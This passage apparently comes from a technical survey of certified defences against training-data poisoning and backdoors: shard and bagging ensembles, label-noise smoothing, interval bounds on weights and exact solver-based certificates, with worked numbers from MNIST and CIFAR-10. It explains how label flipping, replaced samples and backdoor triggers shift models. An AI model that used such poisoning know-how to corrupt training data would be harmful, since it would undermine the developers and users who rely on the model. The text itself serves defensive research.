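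*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns this reasoning into a collective certificate. It assumes that the attacker can corrupt any set of base models within a fixed budget and fully control how those models vote on every test input. A solver then looks for the set that changes the most predictions. If the worst set changes 2,000 out of 10,000, at least 8,000 predictions will stay the same under any attack within the budget, though the certificate doesn't identify which ones.

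The exact calculation is impractical for large test sets. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the test inputs into small groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the damage. This gives the attacker a full budget for each group, so the total is a valid bound, and it is tighter than the bound from giving the attacker a full budget for each input. On CIFAR-10, it was also tighter than the bound from running the solver on the whole test set, because the solver ran out of time on the larger problem.

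With 50 shards and a budget of five insertions or deletions, pointwise certificates guaranteed that 5,864 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would stay correctly classified, while the grouped calculation guaranteed 6,147. At a budget of ten, the figures were 4,705 and 5,113. On the two-class Electricity dataset, with 20 base models and a budget of one, the number of predictions an attacker might change fell from 142 under the pointwise calculation to 85 under the grouped one.

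The Finite Aggregation experiments also measured the gap exactly for a budget of one. DPA with 50 shards certified 67.9% of CIFAR-10 images one at a time and 68.8% collectively. Giving each image a separate budget makes the certificates too pessimistic, but only by a few percentage points on this dataset.

### How loose are the certificates?

Suya and colleagues compared certificates with the damage that known attacks can do. On MNIST, Finite Aggregation with $k=1{,}200$ certified no test images against 600 poisoned samples, 1% of the training set. The best known untargeted attack, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy, used three times as much poison against one ordinary network trained on all the data. Accuracy fell from over 99% to around 90%. On CIFAR-10, an improved version of DPA with 500 shards certified nothing at 0.5% poison, while the best attack at 3% lowered an undefended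 network's accuracy from 95% to 81%.

These zeros are less damning for the certificates than they look, because they mostly reflect the number of shards. Suya and colleagues tested 600 poisoned samples against 1,200 shards on MNIST and 250 against 500 on CIFAR-10. Both budgets are half the number of shards, which is the most that even a unanimous vote can withstand. At 400 poisoned samples, Finite Aggregation still certified 64% of MNIST. Certifying any MNIST prediction at 3% poisoning would take at least 3,600 shards, with fewer than 17 digits in each.

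The comparison is also between a guarantee against every attack and the result of one attack. The guarantee covers even an attacker who uses all the poison to target a single image. There may also be a stronger untargeted attack than the best one known, although Suya and colleagues doubt that any attack could reduce a CIFAR-10 network to zero accuracy with 0.5% poison.

Even so, the certificates are probably too pessimistic at lower budgets as well. Suya and colleagues give two reasons. The certificates allow a separate poisoning budget for each test input, though the collective calculations show that this explains only a modest part of the pessimism. They also assume that a single poisoned sample is enough to take over a shard's model, which on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards means one image outweighing about a thousand others.

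### Looking inside the base models

Whether one sample can do that depends on the base model, which DPA treats as a black box. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) does analyze the base model, for an attacker who can change up to a given number of training labels but cannot change the inputs or add new ones. Its method has two parts, EnsembleCert for the ensemble and ScaLabelCert for the individual models.

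EnsembleCert first finds, for each base model and each class, the smallest number of label changes in that model's shard that would make it vote for that class. It uses these numbers to find the fewest label changes that would change the ensemble's answer, and the certified radius is one less than that total. Suppose five models vote four to one, and changing the vote of any of the four takes ten label changes. DPA certifies one change, based on the margin of three votes. But the attacker has to change two models' votes, which takes 20 label changes, so the true radius is 19.

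Trying every combination of models would take far too long for a large ensemble. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to find, for each rival class, the smallest attack that lets it overtake the original winner. If a third class takes the lead along the way, the prediction has already changed, and the attack needed is no larger. Finding the smallest attack is then a version of the knapsack problem, which means choosing the best set of items within a limit, and a computer can solve it quickly here.

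ScaLabelCert supplies the prices. It relies on a mathematical result about neural networks with extremely wide layers, which behave like a simpler kind of model called a kernel method. A kernel $Q(x,x_i)$ measures how strongly training on the example $x_i$ affects the output for $x$. For two classes, with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and a training setting that strongly limits the influence of each example, the prediction becomes

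$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i y_i\,Q(x,x_i)\Big).$$

Every training label now makes a fixed contribution to the sum, and changing the label reverses the sign of its contribution. The attacker does best by changing the labels that most support the current answer, starting with the largest contribution, until the total changes sign. For example, contributions of 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2 add up to 10. Changing the first label brings the total to 2, and changing the second brings it to −4, so the attacker needs two changes and the radius is exactly one. With more than two classes, the number of label changes needed to turn a model to one particular class is hard to compute exactly, but close upper and lower bounds are available.

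On CIFAR-10, with kernel regression as the base model, an ensemble of ten shards withstood a median of 219 label changes, whereas DPA's formula can certify at most five with ten shards. With 1,000 shards, the median fell to 173. The difference between few and many shards was larger on MNIST, where 12 shards withstood 356 changes and 1,200 withstood 82. As shards get smaller, the new certificate converges to DPA's, because one altered label can change the prediction of a model trained on only a few dozen. The assumption that one sample controls a shard's model is therefore far too pessimistic for large shards but about right for tiny ones.

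A single model trained on all the data sometimes did even better. On CIFAR-10, one model kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 models could certify nothing beyond 500 changes. In telling handwritten ones from sevens, a single kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the point where the best ensemble of the same models had reached zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ask whether partitioning the data helps or harms a base model that is already robust.

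Mohgaonkar and colleagues' results don't yet make large ensembles obsolete. Levine and Feizi's median of 392 label changes on CIFAR-10 is well above the newer median of 219, even though both groups used the same pretrained image features. The medians aren't quite comparable because Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only correctly classified images, but that favours their figure. Using fewer shards helped one kind of base model, but a different kind with many shards may still do better.

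The certificates from ScaLabelCert are also exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network they are approximate, though the difference from the kernel method shrinks as the layers get wider. The CIFAR-10 model had only a single hidden layer, with no non-linear activation, on top of features from another network. EnsembleCert can use certificates for individual models from other sources, including bounds on the training run of an ordinary network, but those bounds are much looser. None of these certificates cover an attacker who inserts new samples, which most users of a deployed system can do.

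### Adding data without retraining everything

DPA suits a growing dataset better than most certificates do. A new sample's hash assigns it to one shard, so only that shard's model needs retraining and the other $k-1$ stay valid. Retraining one model in the CIFAR-10 ensemble takes about a minute and a half on one GPU. Finite Aggregation must retrain $d$ models for each new sample, or 32 in its strongest version. The label-only method of Levine and Feizi normally assigns images to shards by their position in a sorted list, so one new image would shift every image after it. Assigning them by hash avoids this, and on MNIST with 3,000 shards it lowers the median radius only from 645 label changes to 606.

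Retraining only the shards that receive new data saves almost no computation when data arrives in bulk. A batch of 1,000 new samples almost certainly reaches all 50 shards, so the developer has to retrain every model. This takes about as much computation as one pass of training over the whole dataset, and the developer also has to store all the old data.

Continuing from old weights would take less compute than retraining from scratch, and the guarantee can still hold. If each base model starts from its own previous weights, and those weights were trained only on its own shard, a poisoned sample still affects only one vote, however long its influence lasts. Each model's update schedule must also not depend on data in other shards. If the developer updates all the models after every 1,000 new samples, a few insertions shift the timing for every model.

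However, the budget then covers the model's whole history, and new honest data doesn't raise the ceiling of $k/2$. If the conjecture about lethal doses is right, a dataset ten times as large could tolerate about ten times as much poison, but only with more shards. Changing $k$ moves most samples to different shards, so the developer has to retrain from scratch. Developers can also hash by user or by month instead of by sample, in which case the budget is measured in users or months.

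The certificate holds only if the shards are kept completely separate, and it is easy to break that rule by accident. The training code that Levine and Feizi adapted scaled every image with constants computed from the whole training set. A single extreme image could shift those constants, which would affect every model and might change every vote. They fixed this by computing the constants separately for each shard. The same problem arises if the developer tunes the training settings on pooled user data, or starts every base model from one network that has already learned from that data. A shared starting network is safe only if the attacker could not influence its training data, and the certificate then covers only later training data.

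## Voting over random subsamples of the training data

In voting over shards, the number of models determines how much data each one is trained on. Drawing random subsamples instead lets the developer choose the two separately. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that a vote over models trained this way also has a certified guarantee against poisoning.

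Voting over random subsamples is called bagging, and it predates the study of poisoning. From $n$ training samples, the developer draws $k$ at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and trains a base model on the resulting "bag". The developer repeats this for many bags, and the resulting models vote. Here $k$ is the size of a bag, not the number of shards as before.

For a given input, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that a model trained on a random bag gives the most probable answer and the runner-up, respectively. The certificate applies to the ideal vote, in which the most probable answer wins.

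### How far poison can move the vote

Suppose the attacker replaces $r$ of the $n$ samples. A single draw misses all of them with probability $1-r/n$, so the chance that a bag contains at least one is

$$q=1-\left(1-\frac rn\right)^k.$$

Now imagine making the same random draws from the clean dataset and from the poisoned one. Unless a draw lands on a replaced sample, the two bags are identical, and so are the models trained on them. The attack can therefore change at most a share $q$ of the votes. At worst, all of these move from the winner to the runner-up, which lowers $p_1$ by $q$ and raises $p_2$ by $q$. The prediction stays the same if

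$$p_1-p_2>2q.$$

If 100 of 60,000 digits are replaced and each bag holds 30, $q$ is about 4.9%, so a gap of more than 9.8 percentage points is enough. With bags of 100, $q$ rises to 15.4% and the gap has to exceed 30.7 points. Smaller bags are less likely to contain poison, but the models trained on them learn less.

For replacements, the bound Jia and colleagues derive is exactly this rule. They also prove that nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the learner. For any larger number of changes, they construct a learner that has the same vote probabilities on the original data but whose original winner loses or ties on some poisoned version.

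They also show that attacks limited to deleting or inserting samples are easier to withstand. An attacker who can only delete samples can remove bags that favoured the winner but cannot replace them with hostile ones, so the gap has to exceed only $q$. If he can only insert samples, the bags that miss the poison still split their votes as before, so the gap has to exceed only $(1+r/n)^k-1$. In the example with bags of 30, the gap must exceed 4.9 points for deletions and 5.1 for insertions.

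For the same amount of data per model, bagging requires about half the lead that shards do. With 50 digits per model and 100 inserted digits, the winner needs a lead of 8.7 points under bagging and 16.7 under shards. An attacker may be able to aim each insertion at a shard whose model votes for the winner, but random draws spread insertions across bags regardless of how their models vote. However, Levine and Feizi can count the votes of their shard models exactly, which is impossible with bagging.

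### Results on digits and photographs

Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on MNIST, each on a random bag of 100 examples, and certified that 91.1% of test images would be classified correctly despite any 100 changes to the training set. They count replacing a digit as one change, whereas the shard guarantees count it as two, so 100 changes can include more poisoning here than under the shard guarantees.

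They also compared bagging with two earlier methods on the task of telling ones from sevens. At 50 changes, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% and the other two had zero. The comparison favors bagging, because one of the other methods certifies against a number of altered pixels and labels, and so must withstand 785 alterations to cover a single replaced image.

Photographs are harder, because a network learns little from a small bag of them. For CIFAR-10, the standard bag held 500 of the 50,000 images. At that size, even a unanimous vote cannot withstand more than 69 replacements, or 0.14% of the data. With bags of 100, the limit is 345. Jia and colleagues made such small bags usable by taking image features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Certified accuracy rose significantly, but the guarantee assumes that nobody had poisoned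 the ImageNet network.

### Estimating the vote

There are about $10^{143}$ ways to draw a bag of 30 digits from 60,000, so nobody can compute $p_1$ and $p_2$ exactly. The developer trains $N$ models, counts their votes, and calculates a lower bound on $p_1$ and an upper bound on $p_2$. The certificate uses the gap between these bounds. If the winner's lower bound is no higher than the runner-up's upper bound, the method abstains.

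The calculation is simplest when all $N$ models agree. If the true probability of their answer were $p$, the chance of a unanimous vote for it would be $p^N$. A developer who accepts an error probability of $\zeta$ can therefore rule out every $p$ below $\zeta^{1/N}$.

Jia and colleagues allow a total error of $\alpha=0.001$ across all 10,000 test images. They divide it by the number of images and by the ten classes, which leaves $\zeta=10^{-8}$ for each bound. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models then proves that $p_1$ is at least 0.982, so the gap is at least 96.3 points instead of 100.

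This uncertainty matters much more when the vote is close. If the models split 600 to 400, each probability is uncertain by about nine points, so the apparent 20-point gap could be as small as about two. With 10,000 models the uncertainty falls to about three points, so a developer who wants to certify close votes has to train a lot of models.

The confidence level accounts only for the randomness in drawing the bags. With probability at least 99.9%, the bags are representative enough that all the certificates issued for the 10,000 images are correct, whatever the attack. This assumes that the attacker did not know the draws when choosing the poison. An attacker who knew them could pick samples that appear in unusually many bags.

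Chen and colleagues avoid estimation by certifying the particular bags the developer drew. This requires every draw and training run to be reproducible. They also replace the random draws with hash functions to limit how many bags one sample can enter.

### Noise on labels and features

Leaving samples out at random adds noise to a dataset, so bagging is a case of randomized smoothing. This technique feeds many noisy copies of an input to a function and takes the most common output. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers from altered test images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applied it to training by treating the whole process, from dataset to prediction, as the function.

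Their attacker can change labels but not images. The developer flips each training label with some probability $\gamma$, trains a classifier on the result, and repeats. Suppose the attacker changes one label. The probability of any particular set of noisy labels then changes by a factor of at most $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 2.33 for $\gamma=0.3$. If the losing answer in a two-class problem had probability $p$ before the attack, then after $r$ changed labels it has at most

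$$p\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^r,$$

and the prediction holds while this is below one half.

This simple bound is looser than the one Rosenfeld and colleagues use, but it shows why sampling is a poor fit. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models shows, at 99.9% confidence, only that $p$ is below 0.7%, which is enough to certify against five changed labels. If the developer could prove that $p$ is below one in a million, the same bound would certify against 15.

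Rosenfeld and colleagues found a way to bound such small probabilities without training thousands of networks. They take image features from a network that has not learned from the suspect labels, and fit a least-squares classifier to those features. Its prediction depends on a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i a_i y_i$, where the weights $a_i$ depend only on the images. Because the noise in each label is independent, the Chernoff bound limits the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The certificate therefore requires no sampling and has no error probability.

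In the task with ones and sevens, Rosenfeld reports a certified accuracy of 75% with 4% of the labels (about 520) flipped. An undefended neural network did worse than guessing with that many labels flipped. More noise made certified accuracy fall more slowly as the attack grew, but it also lowered accuracy without an attack.

An attacker can change more than labels. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model reacts to a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, and later adds that trigger to a test input. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) certifies against this by adding Gaussian noise to the features of every training sample and to the test input. Its budget limits the total distance the attacker can move the data. This total is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, so moving 100 images by one unit each uses up a budget of ten.

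RAB keeps every poisoned image in the training set, so the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of poisoned images, and it soon obscures the images. Weber and colleagues also acknowledge that to get a certificate, a defender has to know an upper limit on the size of the trigger and on the number of poisoned samples.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with noise. Each model trains on a small bag in which the developer has randomly flipped some features and labels. Most bags contain few or no poisoned samples, so the noise only has to hide those few. The paper reports tests on images and malware detection.

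The method's budget is the number of changed features, so an attacker who alters every pixel by a barely visible amount exceeds it. The method also treats the label as another feature, so it cannot certify against changed labels when, for example, the pixels are black or white but there are ten classes.

### One calculation for many kinds of noise

Each of these methods needed its own proof, and changing the noise or the attacker required a new one. Rose and Oprea replace the separate proofs with a general calculation based on $f$-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are. An $f$-divergence applies a convex function $f$ to the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome, then averages the result under one of the distributions.

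Training on noisy subsamples gives a distribution over datasets, and poisoning shifts that distribution. Rose and Oprea first bound the divergence between the clean and poisoned distributions under any allowed attack. They then check whether a shift of that size could overturn the vote by solving a small optimisation problem with three unknowns: the new probabilities of the winner, the runner-up and everything else.

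Bounding the divergence looks hopeless at first, because there are $n^k$ possible bags. But each clean bag has a poisoned partner made from the same draws, and the divergence between the two distributions is at most the average divergence between partners. For many kinds of noise, that depends only on how many poisoned samples the bag contains. If $s$ is this number, $\varepsilon$ the furthest that the attacker can move one image and $\sigma$ the amount of Gaussian noise, the bound is

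$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr(s)\;\delta\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt s}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is a known function for each choice of $f$. The sum has only $k+1$ terms.

In an example with 60,000 digits, bags of 100, 100 poisoned images with their labels intact, and $\sigma=0.5$, about 85% of the bags contain no poisoned image and 14% contain exactly one. Total variation, the simplest $f$-divergence to use, measures the largest share of votes that can change. If the attacker can move each image by a distance of one, this share, $\tau$, is 10.7%, so a gap of 21.4 points is enough, compared with 30.7 for bagging without noise. At a distance of two, the required gap rises to 29.4 points. Rose and Oprea's stronger divergences can only lower these figures, but in their MNIST experiments too, the noise gave much larger radii at a distance of one and almost no benefit at two.

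Those distances are very small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so turning one pixel from black to white is a distance of one, and doing this to four pixels is a distance of two. The noise also makes the models less accurate when there is no attack. Plain bagging is the better choice against an attacker who can supply a whole image.

The framework does better against backdoors. On images of ones and sevens, it certified over 45% of test images with 2% of the training data poisoned, while RAB could certify none when more than 0.5% was poisoned. Here too, the attacker could move each poisoned image, and the test image, by a distance of at most one.

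Noise on the labels helped only in tasks with two classes. An image can lose some of its pixels and still be recognisable, but a training example has only one label. In the task of telling ones from sevens, strong noise on both features and labels produced certificates that covered poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set.

Rose and Oprea show that their calculation gives exactly the same certificates as Zhang and colleagues, Jia and colleagues for replacements, and Weber and colleagues for a budget on total distance. It also shows that BagFlip's certificates may understate how robust real learners are. BagFlip's proof allows for a learner that uses information about which samples its bag came from, which real learners don't do.

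The experiments used 10,000 models for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble. Rose and Oprea treat the learner as a black box and say the best balance between small bags and heavy noise is still poorly understood.

For a system that learns from its users, the more serious restriction is that the framework excludes insertions, because every new rating is an insertion. A developer could get around this by training on a fixed number of ratings per cycle, so that each fake rating replaces an honest one. Without such a quota, the framework doesn't cover the most obvious attack, which is adding fake ratings.

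*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) does cover adding and removing samples. It starts from differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record has much effect on the output of a randomised procedure. It can certify training methods that provide this guarantee, but Rose and Oprea point out that its budgets are mostly less detailed about how far the attacker may alter each sample. One version trains models on disjoint shards and adds noise only to the test input, so the developer can train the models once and use them for any number of certifications.

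### When the dataset grows

A growing dataset helps bagging in a way that it doesn't help a fixed set of shards. The rule depends on $r/n$, so if the bag size and the vote probabilities stay the same, the guarantee covers about ten times as much poison when there is ten times as much data. With bags of 30, a gap just above 9.8 points covers 100 replacements among 60,000 samples, or 1,000 among 600,000. The share of the data that can be poisoned does not grow. With bags of 30, it never exceeds 2.3%, and each model trains on at most 30 samples, however much data the developer collects.

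The rule also requires every bag to be drawn uniformly from the current dataset. Suppose 1,000 new samples, ten of them poisoned, join 60,000 old ones. If the developer adds models trained on bags of 100 drawn only from the new batch, 63% of those bags contain a poisoned sample, compared with 1.6% of bags of 100 drawn from the combined dataset.

The developer can reuse the old bags by correcting them. For each place in each bag, he keeps the old sample with probability 60/61 and otherwise replaces it with a randomly chosen new sample. The corrected bags have exactly the same distribution as fresh draws. This changes about 81% of bags of 100, compared with 39% of bags of 30, and the models trained on the changed bags need retraining. If there are 1,000 models with bags of 100, retraining them all means processing 100,000 samples per pass, less than twice the size of the dataset. With 10,000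 models, the total is more than sixteen times the size.

Continuing from old weights takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but it weakens the guarantee. A base model that trains on 100 new random draws at every update has trained on 1,000 draws after ten updates. Any one of them, if poisoned, may have changed its vote, so its effective bag size is 1,000. Even with a unanimous vote, the guarantee would then hold only if at most 0.07% of each batch were replaced, down from 0.69% after the first update. Models trained on shards avoid this problem.

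Each new round of certificates adds another chance that an estimate is wrong. The proof by Jia and colleagues covers one ensemble and a fixed number of test inputs, so a developer who certifies 10,000 inputs after each update has to divide $\alpha$ among the updates as well as the inputs. When the models agree, this lowers the proven gap only slightly. For a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, spreading the same total error over 1,000 updates lowers the gap from 96.3 points to 95.0.

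A developer who doesn't know how many updates there will be can allow an error of $\alpha/(t(t+1))$ at update $t$. These amounts add up to at most $\alpha$, however long the system runs.

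## Bounding every set of weights that poisoned training could reach

Certificates based on votes treat the learner as a black box and require the developer to train many models. A developer who wants to train only one can instead follow its training step by step and calculate how far poison could have moved each weight. The method in *Abstract Gradient Training* stores a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Together, these limits define a box that contains every model the attacker could have produced within the poison budget.

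The method applies to neural networks trained by gradient descent. At each step, the learner takes a batch of $b$ samples and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\frac{\alpha}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i(\theta),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for sample $i$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Poison in the current batch changes some of these gradients directly. Poison in earlier batches changes the rest too, because it has moved the weights at which the learner calculates them. The intervals have to cover both effects.

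### One training step

Training starts from fixed weights that the attacker cannot influence, so every interval has zero width at first. At each step, the method first bounds each sample's gradient over all the weights in the current box by passing intervals through the network instead of numbers. For example, if a weight is between 1 and 2 and its input is between 3 and 4, their product is between 3 and 8. A forward pass followed by a backward pass gives limits $l_i\le g_i(\theta)\le u_i$ for each sample and each weight.

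The attacker may replace up to $n$ samples in the batch with anything he likes. A replacement could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the learner has to clip gradients, which means cutting any value above $\kappa$ down to $\kappa$ and raising any value below $-\kappa$ to $-\kappa$. To find the largest possible average gradient for a weight, the method drops the $n$ smallest upper limits and puts $\kappa$ in their place. The smallest possible average works the same way in reverse:

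$$G_U=\frac1b\Big(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest } u_i+n\kappa\Big),\qquad G_L=\frac1b\Big(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ smallest } l_i-n\kappa\Big).$$

The new lower end of the interval is the old one minus $\alpha G_U$, and the new upper end is the old one minus $\alpha G_L$.

Suppose a batch has four samples with gradients of −0.5, 0, 0.2 and 0.7 for some weight, and the attacker can replace one. The clean average is 0.1. With $\kappa=1$, the attacker can raise the average to 0.475 by replacing the −0.5 with 1, or lower it to −0.325 by replacing the 0.7 with −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the clean update lowers the weight by 0.01, while a poisoned one could lower it by up to 0.0475 or raise it by up to 0.0325.

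The method repeats this calculation separately for each weight. The worst sample to replace usually differs between weights, but a real attacker has to choose one set of replacements for all of them. The box is therefore larger than necessary, but it still contains every model the attacker could produce.

If the attacker can only alter samples within set limits, the method adds up the $n$ largest changes they could make to the gradients, and the learner doesn't need to clip gradients. For deletions, the method averages the most extreme gradients that could remain.

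The proof assumes that the starting weights, training settings and order of the data are the same with and without the attack, so a replacement has to take the exact place of the original sample. If the learner takes samples from a queue, one inserted sample pushes every sample behind it back one place and changes every later batch. A developer who expects insertions would need to give each contribution a fixed place.

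### From intervals to certificates

After training, the developer can pass a test input through the network with the final intervals as weights, which gives a range for each output. This is enough to certify against three kinds of attack:

- An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse in general. The developer finds the highest loss that the ranges allow on each test input, and the average is an upper bound on the test loss.
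- A targeted attack tries to change particular predictions. A prediction is safe if the lowest possible score for its class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The developer can also choose to tolerate some errors, such as a car mistaking a lane marking for a person, but not the reverse.
- A backdoor attack also alters the test input, so the developer replaces the input with an interval too.

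One training run provides certificates for any number of test inputs. Like voting, the method also works on data that is already poisoned, because the box of reachable weights then includes those of the clean model.

### What the method managed in practice

The developers of the method tested it on four tasks:

| Task | Model | Training samples | Batch size | Seconds per step, ordinary training | Seconds per step, with intervals |
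|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | classifier using 32 features per image | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Retinal scans | two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons | 97,477 | 6,000 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Steering angles from road video | convolutional network with dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons | 31,573 | 10,000 | 42 | 53 |

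In its simplest form, the method takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, because each interval operation needs at most four ordinary ones. Three of the tasks took no more than about twice as long as ordinary training, but the retinal scans took nearly ten times as long. The experiments also bounded the network's outputs with a technique that needs more computation but gives narrower ranges in deep networks.

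For the retinal scans, the developers first trained a model on trusted images that did not include drusen, small deposits in the eye that formed the rarest class. They then trained its dense layer on batches in which half the images showed drusen and might be poisoned. The attacker had to mislabel about 600 images per batch, a fifth of the drusen images, before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before it trained on drusen. Backdoors were much harder to rule out. Even with clean training data, the guaranteed accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could shift each feature of a test image by 0.009.

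On MNIST, training took only three steps, each on the whole training set. Against changed labels, the intervals gave better certificates than the randomized smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues only when there were few changes. They never did better than Levine and Feizi's vote, though that needed 3,000 models.

The developers also ran simple attacks to see how much of the box a real attacker could reach. The poisoned weights stayed close to the clean ones, well inside the intervals. Stronger attacks might move the weights further, but the bounds are probably at least somewhat loose, because the method chooses the worst samples separately for each weight.

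### How uncertainty accumulates

Suppose a single weight is trained with a learning rate of 0.1, gradients clipped to between −1 and 1, and one poisoned sample in every batch of ten. The attacker does the most damage by replacing a sample whose gradient is −1 with one whose gradient is 1. This changes the average gradient by 0.2 and the weight by 0.02. If the attacker can do this at every step, the interval's half-width (the distance from its centre to either end) grows by up to 0.02 each time, reaching up to 20 after 1,000 steps.

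Now suppose each update also shrinks the weight by 1%, a common technique called weight decay. Both ends of the interval shrink too, so the half-width $h$ follows

$$h_{t+1}=0.99\,h_t+0.02.$$

It is about 1.3 after 100 steps and never exceeds 2, because at that point the shrinkage cancels out the new poison.

This example assumes that the gradients of clean samples do not depend on the weight. In a real network they do, which can help the defender. Suppose each clean sample has gradient $\theta-z_i$, so that training pulls the weight towards $\bar z$, the average of the $z_i$. The effect of old poison then fades, as in the running average described earlier. At a learning rate of 0.1, one clean step shrinks a distance $w$ between the weights of two training runs to $0.9w$.

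Interval arithmetic misses this effect. To find the new lower end, it combines the old lower end with the largest possible gradient, which occurs at the upper end:

$$\theta_L\leftarrow\theta_L-0.1\,(\theta_U-\bar z),\qquad \theta_U\leftarrow\theta_U-0.1\,(\theta_L-\bar z).$$

The width therefore grows to $1.1w$ instead of shrinking to $0.9w$. After ten clean steps, the true distance has fallen to about a third of its original size, but the interval has grown to 2.6 times its original width. This happens because the method treats a weight and its gradient as if they could vary independently, even though no single weight can be at both ends of the interval at once.

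Clipping does limit the growth, because no gradient can exceed 1. The half-width therefore grows by at most 0.1 per step, and with 1% weight decay it levels off at 10 or below. But a half-width of 10 would be useless as a guarantee, because with these settings a weight that starts at zero stays between -10 and 10 whatever data the model trains on.

*Abstract Gradient Training* reports that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. Larger batches dilute a fixed number of poisoned samples, and fewer passes leave less time for the intervals to widen. The method also gives weaker guarantees for classification with many classes than for regression or binary classification.

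The number of poisoned samples the guarantee covers also depends on how they are spread across batches. If a model trains for 205 steps and the guarantee allows 100 replacements per batch, it covers 20,500 replacements in total when they are spread evenly. If the attacker can choose which batches they go in, it covers only 100 across the whole dataset, because the attacker could put 101 in one batch. Shuffling the data in a random order the attacker does not know allows a total between these two numbers, but the guarantee then has some probability of failing.

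### Exact answers for very small models

One way to avoid the looseness is to track how the quantities in a training run depend on each other. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, published in February 2026, writes the poisoned data, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Each training sample has a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker has changed it. The weights after each step are also variables, linked by equations to the weights before that step.

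A general-purpose solver then searches for the attack that does the most damage. As it runs, it keeps the best attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage from any attack. When the damage from the best attack equals the upper limit, the developer knows exactly how much damage poison within the budget can do. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

The experiments used tiny models, each a single linear layer, and three datasets with 80, 100 and 320 training samples. On the 100-sample dataset, with an hour for each problem, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only for up to five changed labels. There are already about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100.

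Even so, the exact method did much better than the interval methods, which certified no test predictions on these datasets. One sample has far more influence in a batch of 20 than in a batch of 10,000, so the intervals quickly become too wide to be useful.

The exact method can also show what the worst attack looks like. In a task of predicting how diabetes would progress, the solver could alter 50 of the 320 target values by up to 0.5 each to keep the training loss as high as possible. The attack it found made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

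This approach seems unlikely to scale to a large network. The problem needs a separate variable for every weight at every training step, so a million weights and 1,000 steps would require a billion variables, plus more for the computations inside the network. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests dividing the run into short windows and solving each one separately. Each window would have to start from valid bounds on the weights, so some looseness would still carry over from one window to the next.

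### Skipping the training steps

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) avoids following the training run. It uses the neural tangent kernel, the mathematical description of very wide networks that Mohgaonkar and colleagues later used inside ensembles. With hinge loss and suitable regularisation, an infinitely wide network, once trained, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. As in ScaLabelCert, the prediction for two classes is the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels, here $\sum_i y_i\,a_i\,Q(x,x_i)$, where $Q$ is again the kernel. Training sets the new factors $a_i$, one for each of the $m$ labelled samples, between zero and a fixed limit.

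When training has finished, the $a_i$ satisfy a known set of equations. A solver can use these in place of the training steps, so nothing accumulates from step to step. The attacker in this setting can alter the features of some samples, each by a limited amount, but cannot change labels or insert samples. Gosch and colleagues calculate how far the attacker could move each value of $Q$, then use the solver to check whether any combination of values within these limits would reverse the prediction. If none would, the prediction is certified.

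Most tests of the method used graph neural networks, which classify items using both the items' features and the links between them. One task was to classify scientific papers linked by citations, with ten labelled papers from each of two classes and 1,215 without labels. Some predictions remained certified even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled paper. Networks that used the links had higher certified accuracy than an ordinary network that classified each paper separately.

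The guarantees were close to the best possible for small alterations and looser for larger ones. They were looser partly because, as with intervals on weights, the method bounds each value of $Q$ separately, although a real alteration changes many of them together. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same kind of kernel to certify against changed labels.

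The experiments all used the infinitely wide limit. For a finite network, the certificate holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough. The number of labelled examples, $m$, limits the method even more. The solver's problem has $(m+1)^2+5m$ variables, $2m$ of them binary. Twenty labelled papers give 541 variables, but the 60,000 training digits in MNIST would give about 3.6 billion.

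### Continuing from the intervals

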